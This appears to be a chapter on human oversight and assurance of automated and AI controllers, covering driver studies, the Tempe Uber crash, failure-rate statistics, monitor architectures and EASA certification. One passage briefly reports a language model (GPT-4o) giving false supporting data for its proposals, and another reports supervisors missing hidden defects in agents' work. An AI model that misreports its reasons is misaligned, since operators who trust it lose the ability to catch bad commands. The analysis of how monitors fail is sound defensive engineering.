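A takeover request helps only if the system detects its own problem. Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when it doesn't in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*. In a simulator, 45 people each made five 25-minute city drives with an automated system they had to supervise. Near the end of the last drive, the system ignored a 10 km/h sign and a construction barrier 50 metres beyond it. The display still showed the automation as active. At 30 km/h, drivers had 5.8 seconds between the sign and the barrier.

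In one group of 22 people, who had used a system that worked perfectly until then, 86% intervened only after passing the sign, and two hit the barrier. In the other group of 23, who had experienced five announced handovers in every drive, 65% intervened after the sign, and one crashed. The second group also reacted faster, which suggests that people stay more alert when they regularly encounter a system's limits. However, the groups took part in separate studies months apart, and most participants were young men.

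The simulated car also had a gaze monitor modelled on current rules. It warned drivers who looked away for more than 5 seconds at a time, or for 10 seconds out of 30. Drivers looked away from the road about 20% of the time throughout the five drives, so this measure did not show growing inattention.

Three of the 45 drivers crashed, a rate of one in 15, although with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 18%. If a supervisor misses one failure in 15, supervision reduces crashes by a factor of 15. That is useful, but far less than the factor of a thousand or more that aircraft designers seek from a backup system.

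People monitor a machine less carefully when it rarely fails, which researchers call automation complacency. More reliable automation can therefore make the remaining failures harder to catch. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) summarises a related point from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of automation". Automating routine work leaves people with the hardest task, watching for the unexpected, while they lose the skills they need for it.

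### Who has the steering wheel?

Even an alert driver needs controls that respond clearly. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) had 24 drivers supervise a simulated car that steered towards a motorcyclist once in every automated run. In one mode, the driver and the automation both applied force to the steering wheel. In the other, a light push on the wheel gave the driver full control, and the automation began to take control back once the driver had eased off for a second.

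The more the driver and the automation pushed against each other, the less drivers felt that the car understood them. Drivers also felt less in control when the wheel resisted their inputs. The sample was small and came from one university, so George and colleagues treat the results as preliminary.

Automation that takes back control by itself after an override needs particular care, as the repeated activations of MCAS showed. An override that lasts until the operator deliberately restores the automation would spare the operator from having to override it again and again.

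### The Tempe crash

In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle, a Volvo fitted with Uber's own driving system, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was travelling at about 44 mph, close to the 20 m/s of the car in the example. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

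| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, but the software classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Classification changes repeatedly between "other", vehicle and bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Software plans to steer around an unknown object | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Software predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second, without an alert | Looks up about a second before impact |
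| 0.2 | Alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Operator's input disengages the system | Turns the steering wheel |

The software controlled steering, speed and ordinary braking. Each time it changed the woman's classification, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Uber's designers had also not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

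Uber left emergencies to the operator. If avoiding a crash required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing braking by more than 5 m/s² each second, the software waited for one second. Uber had added this pause because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. If the software still could not prevent the crash within those limits after the pause, it would only slow the car gently. The software predicted the collision 1.2 seconds before impact, but braking within the limits would have taken 1.4 seconds to build up from zero to 7 m/s².

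Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, partly because the two sets of radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and had spent 34% of the driving time looking down. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to start responding, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. She could therefore have overridden the system, but only if she noticed the danger without its help. When she looked up, she had about one second left, well under the average takeover time. Even an alert at the start of the braking pause would have come too late for most drivers.

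Investigators named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash and described her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. She had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode. The investigators also listed Uber's poor safety practices among the contributing factors. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one, and its supervisors rarely checked the video from inside the vehicles.

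Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and in 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment. Her power of override made it easy to hold her responsible, but Uber had made the decisions that left her as the only protection in an emergency. Making someone legally responsible for a system does not ensure that they can control it.

### Do written explanations help?

A language model can give reasons for what it proposes, which might help an operator understand a situation quickly. But the reasons may be false, like the historical data that GPT-4o cited in the greenhouse experiment. An operator who trusted such an explanation would have more confidence in a bad command.

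Experiments suggest that over-reliance on a model's answers is a general risk. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered factual questions with a model's help. Explanations made them rely more on the model's answers, right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. The participants were not plant operators, but time pressure in a control room would probably make careful checking even harder.

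*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied people who supervised AI agents. These supervisors caught hidden defects more often immediately after a visible failure, but the effect was smaller if the agent had completed a task correctly in between. They also checked less when they had little time, or when the generated code was too long or unfamiliar to inspect efficiently. An operator who has just seen ten good proposals may therefore be less likely to notice a defect in the eleventh.

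The result about sources suggests a better design for control rooms, in which the model lists the sensor readings behind its proposal and conventional software displays the actual readings beside it. The operator could then check the proposal against the readings instead of relying only on the model's prose. Nobody appears to have established how well this works in a fast-moving emergency.

### What Article 14 requires

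The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems in its Article 14. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The measures have to suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect abnormal behaviour;
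- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system safely with a stop button or a similar procedure.

The article does not directly bind makers of cars and aircraft, which have their own safety laws, but the EU must take its requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. Uber's vehicle is still a useful test of the article's wording. The operator had the power to intervene, since she could disengage the system by braking, steering or pushing a red knob. The article also requires that people can detect abnormal behaviour, which is harder to achieve, and the software gave her no alert when it predicted the collision.

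Article 14 sets no minimum takeover time, and knowing about automation bias does not prevent it. An assessor would need evidence from tests with real operators, and those tests should include failures the operators do not expect. EASA (2026), the EU's aviation safety agency, warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough and tells authorities to ask whether the expected human role is realistic.

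### Making the human task realistic

Designers often start by improving the alerts. After the crash, Uber returned to two operators per vehicle and installed cameras that trigger an alert inside the vehicle and a report to a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. However, responding to an alert can become a habit. Train drivers use a dead man's handle, a device they must operate regularly to show that they are awake. *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026) reports that drivers in a simulator rarely missed it and that their performance hardly changed between the first and second drives. The response had probably become automatic, so it revealed little about how alert they were.

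A safer design still works if the alert fails. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* describes a simulated car that allowed its driver to sleep. The car gave 30 seconds' warning with increasingly insistent tones, then stopped. At 20 m/s, it would travel 600 metres during the warning, so it has to be able to drive that far and stop without human help. If it can, the driver's override adds protection to a system that already has a safe fallback.

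Slowing the controlled system gives the operator more time. Uber also reduced its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph. With an average takeover time and braking at 6 m/s², the lower speed shortens the total stopping distance from about 88 to 41 metres. The operator of a greenhouse or a large chemical tank may have minutes to respond, but still has to notice the problem. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) cites evidence that automation may be better suited than a person to respond to failures that leave only seconds.

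Requiring approval before each action avoids the takeover problem, because the machine waits for the operator. But a language model that proposes a new target every minute would need 480 approvals in an eight-hour shift, and the operator might soon approve them by habit. Designers can let conventional software accept small, reversible changes within fixed limits and reserve human approval for the few actions that could do lasting harm. They could also insert bad proposals to keep operators attentive, although *Looks Fine to Me* suggests that the benefit of a visible failure fades quickly.

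Remote supervision lets one person help several machines, an arrangement that aviation regulators are also considering. The radio link adds delay, so a remote supervisor is better suited to choosing a route for a stopped car than to steering a moving one. Workload also limits how many cars one person can supervise. If each of 20 cars needs help once an hour for three minutes, one supervisor has no spare time. With ten cars the supervisor is busy half the time, so roughly half of all new requests have to wait.

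## How much evidence does a failure-rate target demand?

In the driving simulator, three of 45 supervisors crashed, so the true crash rate could have been anywhere from about 1% to 18%. Measuring rarer failures takes far more data. A simple rule gives the minimum amount of testing for any target, and the minimum for aviation's strictest target is too large to be feasible.

### The rule of three

Suppose a controller fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, and failures occur independently of one another. The probability that it runs for n hours without failing is

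P(no failure in n hours) = exp(−λn)

The higher the rate, the less likely a long run without failures. Statisticians commonly rule out any rate that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives is the one for which

exp(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

After 300 hours without a failure, an assessor can claim with 95% confidence that the controller fails less than once in 100 hours. To claim a rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour, the assessor needs 3 billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would take a thousand years to fly that many. A single failure during the test raises the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

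The same rule applies to functions that act only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown, with trials in place of hours. In both cases, the test conditions must match those in service, and the software must not change. If engineers change the code after 200 hours, strictly speaking they have to start again unless they can show that the change doesn't affect safety.

### Why testing cannot reach 10⁻⁹

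In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) argued that testing would take too long to confirm very low failure rates. Their target was a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission, or 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. At that rate, one copy of the system would run for an average of over a million years before failing. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

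Engineers normally repair each bug they find and test again, so they might try to predict the final reliability from the trend. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years to appear.

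*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains the slowdown. The bugs that cause frequent failures appear early, and each later repair removes a bug that causes failures less often. In tests of a command-and-control system, the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the total testing time grew almost twelvefold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only direct way to rule that out is another long run without failures.

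Running tests faster than real time helps only with slow systems. Butler and Finelli calculate that 1.3 years of testing could show whether a system that handles one input a day meets the target, if each test took a tenth of a second. A flight controller handles at least ten inputs a second, so the same tests would save no time.

A language model that a car consults once a minute falls in between. If each answer takes 2 seconds, one copy can get through 30 hours of driving decisions in an hour, and 10,000 copies could cover 3 billion hours of driving in about 14 months. However, the test would need 180 billion realistic situations and a reliable way to judge each answer.

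Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a person should believe after a run of t₀ hours without failures. For someone with no other information, the probability of surviving another t hours is

R(t) = t₀/(t₀ + t)

After t₀ hours without failure, the odds of another t₀ hours without failure are therefore even. An assessor who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours must already have seen a billion. Earlier knowledge can shorten the test, but only if it is very strong. To expect a million failure-free hours after testing for 1,000, the assessor essentially has to expect them before the test begins.

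A developer's good record is rarely strong enough evidence to support a failure-rate target. After n successes in n projects, the same kind of reasoning gives the next project a probability of success of (n + 1)/(n + 2), so after ten straight successes the next project still has a 1-in-12 chance of failure. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining a good record with a long test increases confidence, but not dramatically.

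These arguments limit what people can know about a system's reliability before it enters service, not how reliable it can be. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. Regulators have accepted the limits of testing in different ways. Aviation relies on assurance levels. IEC 61508, the cross-industry standard for electronic safety systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level, although it recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out.

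### What a driverless fleet has shown

Car makers face a less extreme target because human drivers crash far more often than airliners do. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, started from the 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads in 2013. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that it does better:

3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

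A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover about 275 million miles. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the fleet would need to record about 96 deaths. At the human death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles and 400 years.

Waymo, Google's sister company, has since built a much larger fleet. It reported reaching 200 million driverless miles in February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The newest peer-reviewed analysis, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million of those miles, up to January 2025. Its authors work for Waymo. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is independent of Waymo, published its own analysis, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).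 The table also includes an insurance-claims study summarised in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing*.

| Analysis | Miles | Result compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's peer-reviewed paper | 56.7 million | 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections; fewer crashes with serious injuries |
| IIHS | About 50 million | 68% fewer crashes that a person would report to the police; 81% fewer injury crashes |
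| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries |

The three results agree, but they come from the same company's cars over overlapping periods, so they are not three independent confirmations. IIHS also had to judge which of the reported crashes a human driver would have reported to the police, and it kept only 22% of the 736 crashes from all companies. Other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) includes their cars by comparing the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage but does not measure rates.

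The evidence is good for injury crashes but very limited for deaths. At the national average rate, human drivers would have had about 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles. Even a fleet with no deaths over that distance could show only that its death rate was below 5.3 per 100 million miles, which is about five times the human average.

The record also applies only to the places where the cars drove. IIHS found that their crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4% higher.

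Neither IIHS's summary nor the abstract of Waymo's paper mentions a software version. Both pool several years of driving, so they support a claim about Waymo's service over that period, not about any one release. If a new version drove 2 million miles at the fleet's earlier crash rate in the IIHS data (64 crashes in 50 million miles), it would average 2.6 reportable crashes. A version with twice that rate would average 5.1. But a version with the earlier rate would still have five or more crashes about 12% of the time, so five crashes would not be enough to tell whether the new version is more dangerous.

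### Simulating rare events

A simulator can produce dangerous situations far more often than real traffic does. Suppose another car cuts in sharply once every 10,000 miles, and the automated car crashes in one of every 1,000 such cut-ins. That is one crash per 10 million miles, so a simulation with cut-ins at the real-world rate would need about a billion miles to produce 100 crashes.

Engineers can instead simulate a cut-in every second mile, which is 5,000 times too often, and count each crash as 1/5,000 of a crash. About 100 crashes then occur in 200,000 simulated miles, and the estimate is

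(100 × 1/5,000)/200,000 = 10⁻⁷ crashes per mile

In this method, called importance sampling, each simulated crash counts as p/q crashes, where p is the probability of the situation in real traffic and q is its probability in the simulation.

The estimate is accurate only if p matches real traffic. If real drivers cut in three times as often as the engineers assumed, the true crash rate is three times the estimate, however long the simulation runs. The simulated sensors, brakes and other drivers must also behave like real ones. The simulator must include every important cause of crashes too, because a hazard it never produces, such as a mattress on the road, adds nothing to the estimate. With 100 crashes, the statistical error is about 10%, but that figure doesn't include errors in p or in the simulator.

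Simulation is most convincing when it shows that a system performs badly. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator that tested the planning software of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system. In about 6,000 test episodes, Autoware crashed once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. The simulator gave it perfect information about traffic lights and nearby objects, so perception errors caused none of the crashes. Even if the simulator overstated the crash rate tenfold, this planner would still crash about 200 times as often as a human driver, but an error that large would determine whether a system about as safe as a person passed or failed.

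### How a monitor changes the sum

Architecture can reduce the amount of testing as well as the risk. Suppose the car's untrusted controller issues an unsafe command at most once in 100 hours, and a monitor that can overrule it misses at most one in 1,000 of those commands. The rate of unsafe commands that reach the brakes is then at most

1/100 × 1/1,000 = 10⁻⁵ per hour

By the rule of three, engineers can support the first number with 300 hours without an unsafe command, and the second with 3,000 trials in which the monitor stops every unsafe command. To support 10⁻⁵ directly, they would have to drive the complete system for 300,000 hours without a failure, or 34 years for one car running day and night. (Two claims at 95% confidence guarantee only 90% for both together. For 95% overall, the engineers need about 370 hours and 3,700 trials.)

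The multiplication is valid only if the monitor's miss rate applies to the unsafe commands that this controller issues. A clean 300-hour test contains none of them, so engineers must invent the 3,000 commands or take them from a simulator. Suppose the monitor misses one in 1,000 in clear weather but one in 10 in fog, and half of the controller's unsafe commands occur in fog. The monitor then misses about one in 20 overall, and the actual rate is about 50 times the calculated rate.

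Adding a layer of checks does not always multiply the probabilities. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that a language-model agent needs three kinds of check because the information they require becomes available at different times. Before the agent acts, software compares its plan with the user's instructions and the rules. Once sensor data arrives, the software checks whether the machine is in conditions it was approved for. During movement, it checks speed and distance. In their example, a care robot has an acceptable plan to visit three rooms, but only the sensor-based check can reveal that one is closed for a clinical procedure.

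Each of these checks covers a different hazard, so a failure of any one can cause harm. If each of the three holds with a probability of 99.9%, the system is safe with a probability of at least 99.7%, however their failures are related. Failure probabilities multiply only when two components protect against the same hazard and both have to fail. Bensalem and colleagues also list estimating these probabilities as an open problem, because an agent's successive actions are not independent trials.

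### When one fault defeats both

Now suppose the controller and the monitor use the same distance sensor, and once in 10,000 hours it reports a clear road when a lorry is ahead. The controller keeps its speed and the monitor approves. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Its rate has to be added to the result of the multiplication:

10⁻⁵ + 10⁻⁴ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ per hour

| Change to the design | Both fail separately | Shared fault | Total per hour |
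|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Monitor ten times better | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Shared fault reduced a hundredfold | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |

Almost all the remaining risk comes from the sensor, so a better monitor hardly helps. A second sensor that works on a different physical principle might help a lot.

The tests described above would probably not reveal the problem. The sensor fault has a 97% chance of not occurring during the 300 hours, and the 3,000 trials miss it if engineers feed bad commands to a monitor whose sensor is working. Showing by driving alone that shared faults occur less than once in 100,000 hours takes 300,000 hours, which is the test the division was meant to avoid. For a mass-produced sensor, the manufacturer's field records may provide this evidence, but a newly trained vision network that serves both components has no such records.

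The reliability gained by running several versions of a program depends on whether they fail independently. Butler and Finelli considered three separately written programs that vote once a second, each with a failure probability of one in a million per execution. If the programs fail independently, the system fails at a rate of about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without that assumption, the rate could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻² per hour. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than independent programs would.

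Programs built by different teams sometimes fail on the same input because the teams made the same mistake. Littlewood and Strigini give a subtler reason: some inputs are harder than others for every program. If one program fails on an input, the input is probably difficult, so a second program is more likely to fail on it too. Snow on the road may well be such an input for two vision networks, even if different companies trained them on different data.

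Butler and Finelli warn against concluding that programs fail independently because a test showed no joint failures. If each program fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would most likely show no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed independence would underestimate the risk several hundredfold.

### Putting the evidence into a safety case

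A safety case must connect numbers like these to the decision to put the car on the road. It states a claim, such as "the car causes a crash less than once in 100,000 hours on dry motorways", divides it into smaller claims that evidence can support, and explains why these are together sufficient. A good case also records the doubts, often called defeaters, that could overturn it.

| Claim | Evidence | Possible doubt |
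|---|---|---|
| The controller issues an unsafe command at most once in 100 hours | 300 clean hours | The tests took place mostly in light traffic |
| The monitor misses at most one in 1,000 | 3,000 successful trials; a proof of the braking rule | The trial commands may differ from real ones |
| Shared faults are rare enough | Two kinds of sensor; field records | Low sun may blind both |
| The tested software is the software in service | Version records | The supplier may have updated the language model |

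If the team cannot resolve a doubt, it has to gather more evidence, change the design or make a weaker claim. It might answer the doubt about low sun by keeping the car off the road around sunrise and sunset.

Bloomfield and Rushby advocate Assurance 2.0, a stricter version of this method that they developed. A finished case should be "indefeasible", meaning that after a determined search nobody knows of a doubt that would overturn the decision. The case should also state how confident people are in each claim and how bias may have affected their judgment. An indefeasible case can still be wrong if nobody thought of the decisive doubt, so its value depends on how hard critics have looked.

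The University of York's AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) provides a template for the part of the safety case that covers a trained component. Its six stages are defining the component's role, setting its safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage produces evidence and part of the argument.

AMLAS was designed for networks that learn from a fixed set of labelled examples. AMLAS-RL adapts it to reinforcement learning, and its running example is a wheeled vehicle that must reach a goal without colliding. A reinforcement-learning policy generates its own training data by acting, so the safety case has to justify the simulator and the reward instead of a data set. A template like this helps a team remember each stage, but it doesn't strengthen the evidence at that stage.

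### The case for layered assurance

Traditional assurance reaches very low failure rates by combining tests with a nearly complete understanding of how the system works. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) consider that understanding infeasible for a trained network at present, so they rely on guards to contain its failures.

They contrast this with efforts to make the AI component itself trustworthy through careful training, fine-tuning and testing. They see merit in both approaches and describe a spectrum based on how much the safety case depends on the AI component's own reliability. In the example of the car and its monitor, the case relies on the AI component only to issue no more than one unsafe command in 100 hours. A guard can have its own guard, as long as the last one is conventional software that people fully understand.

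A monitor simple enough to understand also makes independence less of a problem, because it may have no design flaw at all. Suppose the probability that it has any flaw is at most one in 1,000, and the controller issues unsafe commands at an average rate of at most 1/100 per hour. Even if a flawed monitor missed every unsafe command, the expected rate of missed commands would be at most 1/100 × 1/1,000, or 10⁻⁵ per hour. This bound holds even if the controller and monitor fail on the same inputs. However, the one-in-1,000 figure is a judgment about the proof and the people who checked it, and it does not cover a faulty sensor.

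Bloomfield and Rushby concede that cars and many other machines need AI to perceive their surroundings, so their guards often need it too. They suggest using different kinds of perception and dividing the operating conditions into small, well-defined domains. These measures probably reduce shared failures, but the size of the reduction is uncertain for the reasons Butler and Finelli gave. Bloomfield and Rushby's argument is therefore strongest for hazards that a simple instrument can measure, such as pressure in a tank, and weaker for those that need AI to detect, such as a pedestrian in the rain.

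### Language models as authors of safety cases

A full safety case takes a great deal of expert work, and the FAA's AI roadmap suggests that AI could generate certification documents automatically. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman (2025) looked for evidence that this is effective. They found 14 publications that proposed using language models to write arguments, find defeaters or translate arguments into formal logic. Eight included an evaluation, but they concluded that none had shown that its proposed use works.

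Some studies tested a model on the notation of safety cases, which it could have learned from manuals on the internet. Others checked whether a model could reproduce arguments or doubts that people had already written. In one, a model had to list defeaters for 58 statements in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider, and it fully matched more than half of the human list. But the examples were older than the models' training data, so a model may have been repeating what it had read. The examples were also small academic cases that left out much of what a safety case for a real aircraft needs.

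The review dates from May 2025, and later models would probably score higher on the same tests. But higher scores would not fix the flaws in the tests or show how well people supervise the result. Graydon and Lehman argue that thinking through the hazards is the hard part of a safety case, and that checking a machine's text differs from writing one's own. A fluent draft may tempt engineers to skip thinking through the hazards.

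Using a language model to find doubts about a safety argument looks safer than using it to write the argument, since an engineer can easily discard a bad suggestion. But the team may stop looking for doubts once the model has produced a long list. Graydon and Lehman also point out that a simple checklist of common defeaters might work as well, and that a fair test should compare the two.

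## What do aviation authorities require?

A team can build a careful safety case for a learned controller without knowing whether an authority will accept that kind of evidence. For aircraft, that authority is the FAA in the United States and EASA in the EU. Both agree that existing software standards are not enough for trained networks. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, EASA writes general guidance first and then applies it to products, while the FAA takes individual products through its existing procedures and expects broader standards to follow.

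### How EASA divides authority

EASA classifies AI applications into four levels by how much authority people give them. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the agency's latest guidance, explains how the levels subdivide. The last column applies the levels to the car.

| Level | What the AI does | What the person does | In the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | Has no direct contact with it | Filters radar data for later study |
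| 1A | Sharpens what the person perceives | Makes every decision | Highlights a lorry in fog |
| 1B | Helps the person choose | Makes every decision | Recommends a following gap |
| 2A | Acts to help the person reach a goal | Can override at any moment | Holds the gap that the driver requested |
| 2B | Works with the person towards a shared goal | Can override at any moment | Plans and makes lane changes jointly with the driver |
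| 3A | Decides and acts with full authority | Watches from a distance and steps in when alerted | Drives alone, with a control room on call |
| 3B | Decides and acts with full authority | Has no part in the operation | Drives alone, with no control room |

One of EASA's example cases is an automatic taxiing system that it studied with Boeing. The crew can override or disconnect the system at any time, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *EASA discusses autonomous operations in new artificial intelligence paper*.

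The meaning of Level 3A has changed. Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility* reported during an earlier consultation that a person would supervise a Level 3A system and could override it, while nobody could override a Level 3B system. In the newer version, the person at Level 3A steps in after an alert. This is a weaker check because it works only if the system detects its own problem early enough. For example, Uber's test vehicle in Tempe sounded its alert 0.2 seconds before impact.

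EASA's scale also measures something different from Eslami and Yu's, which classifies systems by what they may change while running. A frozen network that flies an aircraft without human supervision would be Level 1 on their scale and Level 3B on EASA's.

The evidence EASA wants depends on both the AI level and the assurance level, and one can be low while the other is high. For example, a display that marks the runway in fog has a low AI level because the pilot makes every decision, but it needs a high assurance level because a false marking just before landing could cause a crash.

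For now, EASA will accept learned components only below assurance levels A and B, and only if developers trained them offline on labelled examples (supervised learning). A reinforcement-learning policy that moves an aircraft's control surfaces would normally fail both conditions. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that a learned component does not get a lower assurance level simply because it is part of a larger system.

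### Learning assurance

EASA replaces line-by-line review with learning assurance. The applicant must show that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process. It must also show that the trained model meets its requirements, works on inputs that were not in its training data, and tolerates disturbances.

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements leading down to code on one side and tests leading back up on the other. EASA adds another V for learning, which makes a W. EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II* (2021), a joint study with a company that develops visual landing guidance, names many of the stages. For a network that estimates the gap to the vehicle ahead from a camera image, they might look like this:

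1. Engineers set the requirements. The estimate may never be more than 1 metre too long, for gaps of 10 to 100 metres in daylight.
2. They collect images, measure the true gaps with a laser, and divide the images into training, validation and test sets.
3. They choose the type of network, the training method and the measures of performance.
4. A program trains several networks on the training set, and the engineers use the validation set to choose one.
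5. They measure its errors on the test set, which played no part in training or selection. This completes the learning V.
6. They convert the network into code for the car's computer.
7. They check that the converted network still performs as well as the original.
8. They test the whole system against the requirements from step 1.

Step 7 is necessary because developers usually train networks on powerful machines and then convert them for a smaller computer, which may round numbers differently. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that EASA expects applicants to document each conversion and show that it does not degrade the network. If the computer or the development tools change later, the applicant has to work out which evidence still holds.

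EASA prefers applicants to rely as little as possible on the training software. Applicants who want to argue that the training process reliably produces safe networks have to get that software qualified. Otherwise, they have to base their case on tests of the finished, frozen network.

### Enough data, and evidence of generalisation

The data must be accurate, correctly labelled, complete and representative of the conditions in service. Completeness quickly becomes impractical. If ten factors, such as weather, light and road surface, can each take four values, there are 4¹⁰ combinations, or just over a million. Engineers could instead cover every pair of values, which is only 720 pairs. But the data might then contain no image of a white lorry on a wet road in low sun, even though it includes each pair of those conditions.

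EASA also asks for a generalisation bound, which is a limit on how much worse the network may do on new inputs than on its training data. The most direct way to get one is from the test set. If the estimate is more than 1 metre too long in 50 of 10,000 independent test images, the true failure rate is below about 0.63% with 95% confidence. That would not meet the requirement in step 1, but engineers can use the figure to work out how high a failure rate the rest of the system has to tolerate.

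Learning theory offers another method, which uses the training data and the size of the network. In its simplest form, with 95% confidence,

true error rate ≤ training error rate + √((b·ln 2 + ln 20)/2n)

where b is the number of bits needed to store the network's parameters and n is the number of independent training images. With a million images and 1,000 parameters of 8 bits each, the square root is about 0.05, so the true rate is at most 5 percentage points above the training rate. With a million parameters of 32 bits each, the square root is about 3.3. Since no error rate can exceed 1, that bound says nothing. Sharper bounds exist, but for a large network a separate test set is usually more informative.

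Both calculations assume that the images are independent and were taken in the same conditions as the system will meet in service. A camera that takes 20 images a second produces 10,000 in just over eight minutes. Most are nearly identical to the images just before and after them, so they count as far fewer than 10,000 independent tests.

A learned control policy raises a further problem because its commands determine which states it reaches next. A policy that brakes slightly late leaves short gaps to the vehicle ahead, and data recorded from careful drivers may not include gaps that short. A bound calculated from such data would not cover the policy, which is one reason reinforcement learning needs its own guidance. EASA has funded or run a project on these questions, called MLEAP, to find practical ways to test generalisation, data completeness and robustness.

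### The operational design domain as a substitute for traceability

A trained network lacks the links between code and requirements that DO-178C relies on. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* explains that EASA substitutes a precise description of the conditions in which the system is meant to work. The operational domain covers the whole system, and the operational design domain describes the AI's part in more detail. The reviewer can then check whether an output occurred in conditions for which the applicant has shown that the system performs well.

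For the camera, the domain might specify a minimum brightness, a maximum rainfall and gaps of 10 to 100 metres. This is weaker than tracing each piece of code to the requirement it exists to meet, because the domain covers only the conditions in which somebody has checked the results, and the network can still be wrong within them.

The substitute works best if the machine can detect when it is leaving the domain. A light meter can detect dusk, but no simple instrument can detect a type of lorry that was missing from the training data. Engineers could add a network that recognises unfamiliar images, but they would then have to assure that network too.

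EASA also wants explanations suited to their readers. Engineers and accident investigators need technical detail, while a pilot needs the relevant facts in time to act on them. The system must record data for investigations and for safety checks throughout its time in service.

### Which documents are final?

In October 2026, only two of the six main documents were final, and neither is a binding rule.

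| Document | Date | Scope | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 2 | March 2024 | Machine learning at Levels 1 and 2 | Published guidance |
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | 3 June 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 | Comments closed on 12 August |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | 10 November 2025 | General requirements for trustworthy AI | Comments closed in March |
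| EASA's follow-up proposal | Planned for 2026 | Individual areas of aviation | In preparation |
| ED-324/ARP6983, a joint industry standard | Due 31 December 2026 | Supervised learning up to assurance level C | Draft |
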